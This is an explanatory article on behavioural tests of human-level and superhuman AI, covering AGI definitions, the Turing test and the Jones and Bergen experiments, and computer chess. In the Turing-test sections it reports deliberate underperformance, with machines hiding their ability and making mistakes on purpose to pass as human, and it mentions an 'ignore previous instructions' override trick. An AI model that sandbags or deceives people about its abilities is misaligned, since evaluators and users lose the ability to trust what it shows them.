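# Behavioural tests for human-level and superhuman AI

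## What it means to judge a machine by its behaviour

A behavioural test of artificial intelligence (AI) judges a system only by what it does, not by how it works inside or whether it is conscious. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Researchers have since tested machines on board games, puzzles, paid work and open problems in mathematics.

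Nearly all of these tests compare machines with people. Many are based on the proposal that a machine has passed human intelligence in a domain once people can no longer compete with it there, a point called the *competition threshold*. This definition leaves open what counts as competing and which people are competing.

### Why researchers judge by performance

Psychologists do not agree on what intelligence is, so an engineer cannot simply open up a machine and look for it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces the rival theories back to 1904, when Charles Spearman explained people's test scores by one general ability plus skills specific to each task. Louis Thurstone named seven "primary" abilities in 1938, Robert Sternberg proposed three in 1985, and Howard Gardner's longer list includes musical and interpersonal intelligence. Some of these theories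 are compatible (a general ability can sit above several narrower ones), but they mostly explain why one person scores higher than another and give little help with a computer program.

Part of the trouble is that AI researchers borrowed the word "intelligence" from ordinary speech, where, according to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), it never had a settled meaning. The same paper distinguishes *human-like* intelligence, which works by processes comparable to a person's, from *human-level* intelligence, which does as well as a person by whatever means. A machine can have either without the other. The behavioural tests discussed here concern only the level of a machine's intelligence.

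Judging a machine by its behaviour lets a tester set aside disputes about mechanism. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties and look only at what a system accomplishes in each. For memory, they propose to measure how well the system keeps track of information. They leave aside the "short-term" and "long-term" mechanisms that psychologists study because those are specific to human brains.

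Judging a machine by its performance also has a practical basis, because performance is what affects the rest of the world. A program that does an accountant's work changes the market for accountants whether or not it understands a balance sheet. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, defend comparing AI with people partly on this ground, since the comparison helps show when AI can take over human tasks and what risks follow.

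A machine's behaviour can still mislead a tester. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an imaginary "Kludge AI" that engineers stitch together from many narrow programs. It is superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others, and it might fail at anything its builders had not foreseen. A tester who happened to pick only the tasks it does well would think it brilliant. The natural remedy is to test the machine on more tasks, including ones that are new to it.

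### Human-level, superhuman, AGI, superintelligence

*Human-level* has no definite meaning until someone fills in two blanks: which tasks, and which people. A human-level system can do the stated tasks about as well as the stated group. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, calls the unqualified phrase a sociological comparison and denies that it is a definition at all, since people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and no standard list of tasks exists. In Majumdar's formal treatment, the general ability of a system $A$ is an average,

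$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)],$$

where $\Pi$ is the system's score on a task $\tau$, $B$ is its budget of time, computing power and tools, and $\mu$ is the mix from which the tasks come. Everything hangs on $\mu$. Suppose a machine succeeds at 90% of arithmetic tasks and 30% of travel-planning tasks, while a person manages 50% and 80%. On an even mix the person is ahead, 65% to 60%. With three arithmetic tasks for every travel plan, the machine leads 75% to 57.5%, and neither of them has changed.

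Test designers also choose whether to average a machine's results over a task. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) requires a human-level reasoner to do at least as well as people on every instance of a task, so a single problem that people can provably solve and the machine cannot disqualifies it. Few everyday uses of "human-level" are that strict.

*Superhuman* means reliably better than the best people at a stated task or set of tasks. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a machine weakly superhuman if it beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time, and strongly superhuman if it is better than everyone by a significant margin.

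*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. "General" distinguished it from the narrow programs of the time, which could each do one thing, such as filter spam. Many definitions have appeared since. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares those of several companies. OpenAI's requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", whereas Google DeepMind's requires AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual as its standard and leaves out physical skills and specialised economic know-how.

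Two older definitions remain the usual starting points for *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all intellectual domains. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect far ahead of the "best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. Unlike Good's definition, Bostrom's allows a few exceptions. It is also behavioural, because it leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it has experiences.

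### A ladder of relative ability

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* gives the most detailed description of the wide range of ability between "worse than people" and "superintelligent". It is an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and is now also available on the forum LessWrong. Its levels apply within one domain at a time, and most of its examples come from chess.

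| Rung | The machine compared with people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its human operators cannot do | Chess program of 1966 against a master |
| Infrahuman | Definitely weaker, but has some surprising moves | Chess program of 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some; better at some things, worse at others | Home computer of 1991 against a strong amateur |
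| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its results | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far beyond people, because the ceiling is very high or because people miss key principles of the domain | Speed at arithmetic; early signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect; no better performance is possible | Draughts in 2007 |

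The dates are rough, and the entry's editors asked readers to supply a citation for the date on the "efficient" rung. The ladder was meant to show where safety problems would begin. A strictly infrahuman machine's tactics should never surprise its operators. An infrahuman machine's tactics might surprise them, but the overall result should not. From par-human upwards, operators can no longer count on people winning a contest against the machine.

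A machine does not have to climb the rungs in order. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and a person can learn to play perfectly after a little practice. A program that never makes a mistake in this game is therefore optimal, the top rung, without being superhuman. The order can also fail in rich domains, where a machine might play far better than any master and still occasionally make a move that a master can see is a blunder. Such a machine is strongly superhuman but not efficient.

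### What "can no longer compete" could mean

In the loosest sense, a machine is superhuman if it *usually wins* against people, though they still win occasionally. In a stricter sense, *no person ever wins*. A third sense, called "efficient", is that *a person's help adds nothing*, so a team of human and machine does no better than the machine alone. This is a different kind of claim, and in most domains a stricter one.

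A machine can meet a stricter one of these standards and still fail a looser one. At noughts and crosses, a perfect program never loses to a person and no advice could improve its play, yet it does not usually win, because any competent adult draws. "No person ever wins" is therefore a poor sign of superiority unless the machine also wins a good share of the games. In backgammon, luck with the dice lets the weaker side win some games, so people will occasionally beat even a program whose decisions cannot be improved, and a test that waits for the last human victory would never end.

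Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* links whether a person can help a machine to whether they can predict its errors. It calls an agent efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically foresee. For example, a heavily traded stock market is often wrong, but nobody can reliably name the direction of its error a month ahead. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program the same way and conclude that a strange move is a good one. When the entry was written, however, a grandmaster with hours to think could still sometimes have found a better move.

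People disagree about how much this threshold matters. One commenter on the entry objected that neither the economic value of a system nor the safety problem it poses changes in any basic way when people's last useful contribution disappears, and that only the difficulty of doing anything useful changes for people at that point. The reply was that a very capable system would plausibly be efficient, unlike a company, whose mistakes outsiders can often see. Both points can be true. The threshold suits the question of when people stop being competitors, which is close to asking how hard it is for them to do anything useful, but it probably comes too late to mark when a machine becomes dangerous or profitable.

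Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider a general version they call "human obsolescence", in which a system performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They decide against using it as their definition of superintelligence because it may be much stricter than they want. It also invites the mistake of thinking that people are no longer needed, when they would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

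### Which people?

These tests all need a human opponent, but the ladder's examples switch from a master in 1986 to a strong amateur in 1991. Fletcher and Vu Khan find the companies' definitions of AGI similarly vague, since any of them could refer to the best person at a task, a random person, an average or the whole of humanity.

Definitions of AGI usually compare the machine with a *typical person*. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system that reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Good ("however clever") and Bostrom ("best human brains") compare the machine with the *best person*. But much human achievement comes from groups. Bostrom grants that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but denies that they are superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". A machine could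 therefore meet Bostrom's definition and still do worse than organised science on a large problem.

*Humanity working together* is the hardest opponent to beat and to define, because its abilities grow with its tools. People could even match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. Nobody can run that contest, but it shows how much a claim about "humans" has to specify before it can be true or false.

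Combining three meanings of "competing" with three opponents gives nine possible claims. The weakest is that a machine usually beats a typical person, which spreadsheets have done at arithmetic for decades. The strongest, that all of humanity together could add nothing to what the machine does, is a different kind of claim, but the same headline could be used for either.

### Uneven abilities, and why "human-level" survives

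Arbital recommends avoiding the term "human-level" because it suggests a human balance of abilities, as if a machine about as good as a person at conversation would also be about as good at arithmetic. Such a machine is unlikely, and somebody always derails the discussion by pointing out that AI will not have a human mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

The evidence supports the complaint. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in many subjects yet fail at some basic tasks, a pattern researchers call "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by subtracting the human average from the machine's score on each task and dividing the result by the human standard deviation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025,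 scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above average on the contest and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so the gap narrowed from about 3.0 to 1.8. Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, and the comparison is slightly awkward because the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline does not.

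Morris and colleagues also point out that no person is equally good at everything, so a machine looks uneven only when its strengths and weaknesses differ from those of a human group. This weakens the objection a little but does not remove it. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, described another problem with unevenness in 2026. If machines had improved evenly, they might have met the various definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the differences between the definitions would hardly have mattered. Instead, a system can satisfy one definition long before another. Toner would retire "AGI" for this reason and keep "superintelligence", which is just as vague but still far enough from present systems to point in a clear direction.

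Most of the field has not followed that advice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting work, still uses AGI primarily to mean human-level general capability. Researchers compare machines with people because people are the only familiar example of broad ability, and because readers have a fair idea of what people can do but not of what a raw score means. Proposed improvements also tend to rely on comparison with people. Romero and colleagues want to replace the single human average with scales for separate abilities, on which the level of a task is $L=-\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it and $B$ is a base estimated from test data. If $B$ were 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do would be at level 3. A machine could then be at level 3 in knowledge and level 1 in reasoning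 without anyone having to decide whether that makes it human-level.

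## The Turing test: passing for a person

In Turing's test, a machine and a person each try to convince a stranger that they are the human. Machines have now passed a standard version. How much this shows about their intelligence depends on details that Turing left open and on objections that philosophers raised decades before any machine came close to passing.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a party game, because settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Their answers are typed so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or handwriting. Turing then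 asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to say which player is human.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample questioning, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a simple chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The answer given, 105,621, is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

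Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular individuals, points out that these figures belong to a prediction about machines around the year 2000, which is separate from the test itself. People often treat them as the rules of the test.

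Turing spent much of the paper replying to nine objections. One was that a machine could not think unless it had feelings and knew that it had them. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that other people think either, and that we normally give one another the benefit of the doubt. Another objection drew on mathematical logic, where Kurt Gödel and others had proved that any machine of a certain kind must fail to answer some questions. Turing replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of similar limits. Ada Lovelace had remarked that a computer can only do what people know how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised their users, and suggested building one that could learn, as a child does. He also took telepathy seriously, and proposed a "telepathy-proof room" in case the human witness could read the interrogator's mind.

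### Length, judges and pass marks

Turing did not say who the interrogators should be or how many of them a machine had to fool. Later organisers made very different choices on both points, so "passed the Turing test" can describe achievements that vary widely in difficulty.

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that Hugh Loebner launched in 1990, rewarded the most human-like program each year whether or not it fooled anyone. Until 1995 the judges had to keep to a single topic for each program. Judges had five minutes with each contestant in 2003 and, from 2010, 25 minutes with a program and a person together. Loebner offered a separate $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a real person, but nobody ever won it. Many researchers dismissed the contest as a publicity stunt, partly because successful programs relied on evasion and stock replies. In 2019 the organisers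 dropped the human contestants and let the public vote on the chatbots, and the contest then lapsed.

Some organisers took a 30% pass mark from Turing's forecast, reasoning that if interrogators are right 70% of the time, the machine fools them the other 30%. At the 2008 Loebner contest, a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges, or 25%. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at another event, and the organiser declared that it had passed. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge.

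A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a much harder test. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000, payable to charity, on whether a computer would pass by 2029, which Kurzweil expects to happen. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people. According to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed by Eugene Goostman and expected many dubious claims of a pass before a real one. In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave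 an 85% chance that a computer would pass the bet's test in time.

Organisers also choose whether the interrogator talks to one witness or two. With only one, the interrogator has to compare the witness with a remembered idea of what people are like, and a score of 50% no longer means that the machine did as well as a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that interrogators in such games judged the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 49.7% of the time, but judged real people to be human 66% of the time.

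### The experiment of Jones and Bergen

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later ran the harder version, with two witnesses. They released the first results in 2025 and a fuller account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes before deciding which was human. The final data covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. The software delayed the machines' replies so that interrogators could not identify them by their speed.

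The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. These are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing. The researchers also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. They gave each language model a basic prompt with an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, and some background about the game and recent news. For GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, they also used a second version of the prompt that added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

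The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

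Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the person. Both models passed with the persona. Interrogators who clicked at random would also have produced a pass, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule that out. Interrogators identified it as the machine in 77% of games.

ELIZA's result also shows how low the 30% pass mark is. The Prolific participants mistook this sixty-year-old program for the human in 27% of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would both have passed easily with their basic prompts, although the students could reliably tell them from people.

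It is debatable how much credit the machine deserves for a persona that researchers wrote. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a language model with no prompt would just say it was an AI. That seems right as a defence of the pass, but the basic prompt already told the models what the game was, and they still could not work out how to behave. Bergen likewise said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

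The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried a known trick for derailing a language model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried either, so those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness to be human was that the witness did not know something.

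### Why 73% does not mean "more human"

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times out of four. A score this far above 50% shows that it behaved differently from the people it was compared with.

Suppose a machine's replies followed exactly the same statistical pattern as a person's. Swapping the two witnesses would then change nothing that an interrogator could see, and so any way of choosing between them, however clever or foolish, would be right half the time in the long run. If $w$ is the share of games in which interrogators choose the machine, perfect imitation gives

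$$w = 1-w = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

GPT-4.5 with its persona had $w = 0.73$, so interrogators were right in only 27% of games, much worse than guessing. They must have noticed some real difference between the witnesses but drawn the wrong conclusion about which was human. Reversing all their verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time, close to the 77% that ELIZA's interrogators achieved with their actual verdicts. By this measure, GPT-4.5 with its persona was almost as easy to tell from a person as ELIZA was. LLaMa, at 56%, came closer to being indistinguishable, though that figure is an average of 45% in one group and 65% in the other.

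Jones and Bergen similarly explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, and that a machine can fit the first idea better than a real person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen still count 73% as a pass because people also differ from one another, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might also win most of the time. That is a fair point about what should count as a pass, but it means the score measures how human a witness *seems*. Jones and Bergen add that the real people might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

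Later work on the transcripts confirms that they contained enough clues to identify the machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the experiment. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of machine-written text, was right in 89%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%. Against witnesses with a persona, the interrogators' accuracy fell to 40% and Claude's to 59%, while GPTZero's held steady. The best language models in the comparison had the advantage of being newer than the machine witnesses, and may have seen text from them in training. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, whose text does not resemble a language model's.

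### Longer chats and better judges

The five-minute games were short, and most of the interrogators had no special training. To address the first problem, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with 205 new people from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models had the persona, and both passed. GPT-5's lead over the real people was only marginally significant. Because the model changed along with the time limit, the drop from 73% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5 does not show that the extra ten minutes helped the interrogators.

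There is little other evidence that longer conversations help judges. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between a conversation's length and the judges' accuracy. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real online group discussions with ones that language models had generated, and picked the real discussion 61% of the time. Length made no significant difference there either. But all these conversations are much shorter than the two-hour interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, where a model that can pass for a person for fifteen minutes could still fail.

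The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2023 experiment, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine. In the later experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. But these were ordinary participants rating their own knowledge, and none had practised with feedback or had a financial incentive to answer correctly. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, to future work. The students did better than the Prolific group, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life.

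### Block's machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine might pass the longest and strictest version of the test and still have no intelligence at all. He imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour. The machine stores the whole list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

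This machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers who wrote them. Similarly, a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once can copy each one's moves against the other, and the resulting brilliant games are no evidence that the player is any good. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so no purely behavioural test can establish it.

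The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes, quite arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test takes about a hundred of them. The number of possible conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block accepts this and says it does not matter. The claim under attack is about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. Others have disagreed on different grounds. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the test on the ground that no memorising machine could pass it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but locates the fault in how it uses language and not in its inner workings, which would leave room for a behavioural test after all.

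Block seems to be right about the concept, but the size of the list matters a great deal to a tester with a real machine, because any machine that exists must produce most of its replies by some means other than looking them up whole. A more practical worry comes from an aside in Block's paper. People get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a modest store of conversations and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. Those tricks alone got ELIZA to 23%, short of 50%, and Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks could not explain a pass, since the machine has to beat a real person in half the games.

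### French's seagulls

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, accepted what Block denied, that a machine able to pass would have to be intelligent, but he thought the test was far too narrow. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify a machine as flying if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail, because the test detects only flight like a seagull's.

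French argues that the Turing test detects intelligence only in someone who has lived a human life in a particular culture. The interrogator can exploit this by asking what French calls *subcognitive* questions, which draw on associations that people build up without noticing. For example, the interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. The interrogator puts such questions to a sample of people beforehand, then picks as the human whichever witness comes closer to their average answers. The answers of a computer that had never cuddled a toy or jumped into a pile of leaves would reveal that it was not human. French thinks banning these questions would not help, because nobody can separate them cleanly from ordinary ones.

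Peter Turney replied in 2001 that a computer could pick up such associations from text. Turney's program estimated how closely two words were related from how near each other they appeared across many millions of pages, and Turney claimed that it gave human-like answers to subcognitive questions. French rejected the claim in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*. Today's language models, which learn from far more text and with far more sophisticated methods, seem to support Turney. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, probably because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. However, the interrogators did not poll people beforehand, so the experiment did not test French's actual method.

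French therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about what a machine could learn without a body, at least for short conversations with untrained interrogators. His seagull argument still holds, because a brilliant machine that thought in an unfamiliar way would fail the test. The students may also have had an advantage because they knew the same campus, which is the kind of cultural effect French described.

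### Why the test stops at human level

Turing saw that the game put machines at a disadvantage. A person who tried to pass for a computer would do badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give the person away. A machine must likewise hide whatever it does better than people. Turing answered that a machine could make mistakes deliberately, and that failing the test would prove nothing anyway, because the test could only give evidence *for* intelligence.

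This works as a defence if the question is whether a machine has reached human level, but not if the question is about anything higher. To pass, a machine that can do a year of a mathematician's work in a day must behave like one that is only as clever as an average adult, and at best both will score 50%. If the more capable machine answers a hard question instantly and correctly, its score goes down. A score above 50% would not reveal the difference either, since it depends on what interrogators expect people to be like. Bergen said that the models in the experiment won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing how much they knew.

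A pass in Jones and Bergen's experiment shows that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation without the other person noticing. This ability matters for fraud, propaganda and jobs made up largely of brief exchanges. Passing also takes real skill with language and some grasp of how people behave. A pass is little evidence that the machine can plan a project or prove a theorem, so it only weakly supports those who cite it as proof that AGI has arrived. People now usually lose to GPT-4.5 at seeming human to a stranger for five minutes, although they won 27% of the games in the experiment.

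At the end of the 1950 paper, Turing also hopes that machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and suggests chess as one place to start. A machine playing chess can show its full ability, whereas one trying to pass for a person must conceal any ability that would give it away.

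## Chess and Go: contests people can no longer win

The date when people could no longer compete with computers at chess varies by a decade or more, depending on whether "can no longer compete" means that the machine usually wins, that no person ever wins, or that a person's help adds nothing. Chess should be the easiest contest to date, because its rules settle who has won and people have played against computers since the 1950s. In the board game Go, people fell behind much faster, but some later learned how to beat the machines again.

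### From beginner to world champion

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program appeared around 1957 and played roughly like a human beginner, though the sources for such early machines are poor. By 1991 a program on a home computer could compete with a strong amateur. Specialised machines were further ahead. In 1988 Deep Thought, which began as a project at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first computer to beat a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) in a regular tournament game. A year later the world champion, Garry Kasparov, easily won both games of a match against it.

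Some of Deep Thought's designers then built its successor, Deep Blue, at IBM. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, losing one game. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, but a single game decided the match, and some people questioned whether the conditions had favoured the machine.

Top players remained competitive with programs for several more years. In 2002 and 2003, three matches against programs running on ordinary commercial computers ended in ties. In one of them, Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, won two early games against Deep Fritz by playing quietly for long-term advantages too far ahead for its search to find. He then lost one game through a blunder and another after a risky sacrifice, and the match finished 4–4.

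In 2005 a chess machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½. That November in Bilbao, Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz in what chess historians usually count as the last human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz in late 2006 without winning a game, and there has been no major match on level terms since.

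### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings has any meaning. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

$$E(d)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives $1/(1+0.1)\approx 0.91$, and a lead of 800 gives $1/(1+0.01)\approx 0.99$. Players who score more than the formula predicts gain rating points, and those who score less lose them.

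The formula also works backwards. A player who scores a fraction $s$ of the available points has performed as if ahead by

$$d=400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6 in 1997, so $s\approx 0.583$ and $d\approx 58$. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would have put him 58 points ahead. Six games are too few to show which of two such close opponents is stronger, and AI Impacts also declines to conclude from the match that Deep Blue was the better player overall.

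AI Impacts prefers 2006, when the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, Rybka 1.2, reached a rating of 2902 and passed the highest human rating, Kasparov's 2851. A lead of 51 points gives an expected score of only about 0.57, so by this standard machines became superhuman with a fairly slight edge. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, while the highest rating any person has ever held was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. That gap gives the program an expected score of 0.98, which would leave Carlsen at his peak with perhaps four draws and no wins in a hundred games.

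### When a human partner stopped helping

Kasparov responded to Deep Blue by pairing human players with chess programs. In June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each consulting a program, and drew 3–3. Later "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any help they liked. In 2005, two amateurs skilled at running chess software unexpectedly won the first tournament of a major series, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Players called human–computer teams "centaurs".

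The economist Tyler Cowen described four ways a person could help a program that would beat them every time, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). The person can steer the search away from unpromising lines, decide when a move deserves more thought, and set a trap in an opening that the opposing program is known to play. Cowen's most important answer was that a person can run several programs, notice where the programs disagree, and have them search those positions more deeply. This takes judgement about which program to trust, but the person doesn't need to play better than any of them.

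In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the benefit of people working with chess computers. He used Stockfish 4, a strong program from 2013, to grade 850 performances by teams in tournaments from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone in the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly under half when he ranked them by the average size of their errors. The second measure seems more relevant to strength, since a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and still be good, so the teams' advantage was probably real but smaller than the move-matching figures suggest.

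Whether human-computer teams could beat programs playing alone depended on the time allowed. Cowen reports that the best teams were still ahead of the best programs at ninety minutes a game around 2008, but that by 2013 players on a computer-chess forum doubted this was still true. At thirty or sixty seconds a game, people had added nothing to a team for some time. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third. Kasparov still thought that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. By 2024 software had taken over even the choice between disagreeing programs, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

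People held out longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), written shortly after Edwards won the 32nd world championship, describes a 2017 game in which Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move prepared beforehand. The move seemed to lose a piece, and both people and programs had missed its strength. Stronger programs based on neural networks now find most such moves. Edwards won the world title with only two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error, and strong events now regularly finish without a single win.

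In a game from that final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent push one pawn a single square. Commenters in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a discussion on LessWrong, disagreed about what this showed. One argued that the plan was beyond what a program could search and that a program alone would have made aimless moves. Another answered that if no superhuman program would consider such a plan, it was probably inferior. The game ended in a draw, which is consistent with both views. A third commenter suggested testing Edwards's set-up against an unmodified program operated by a novice.

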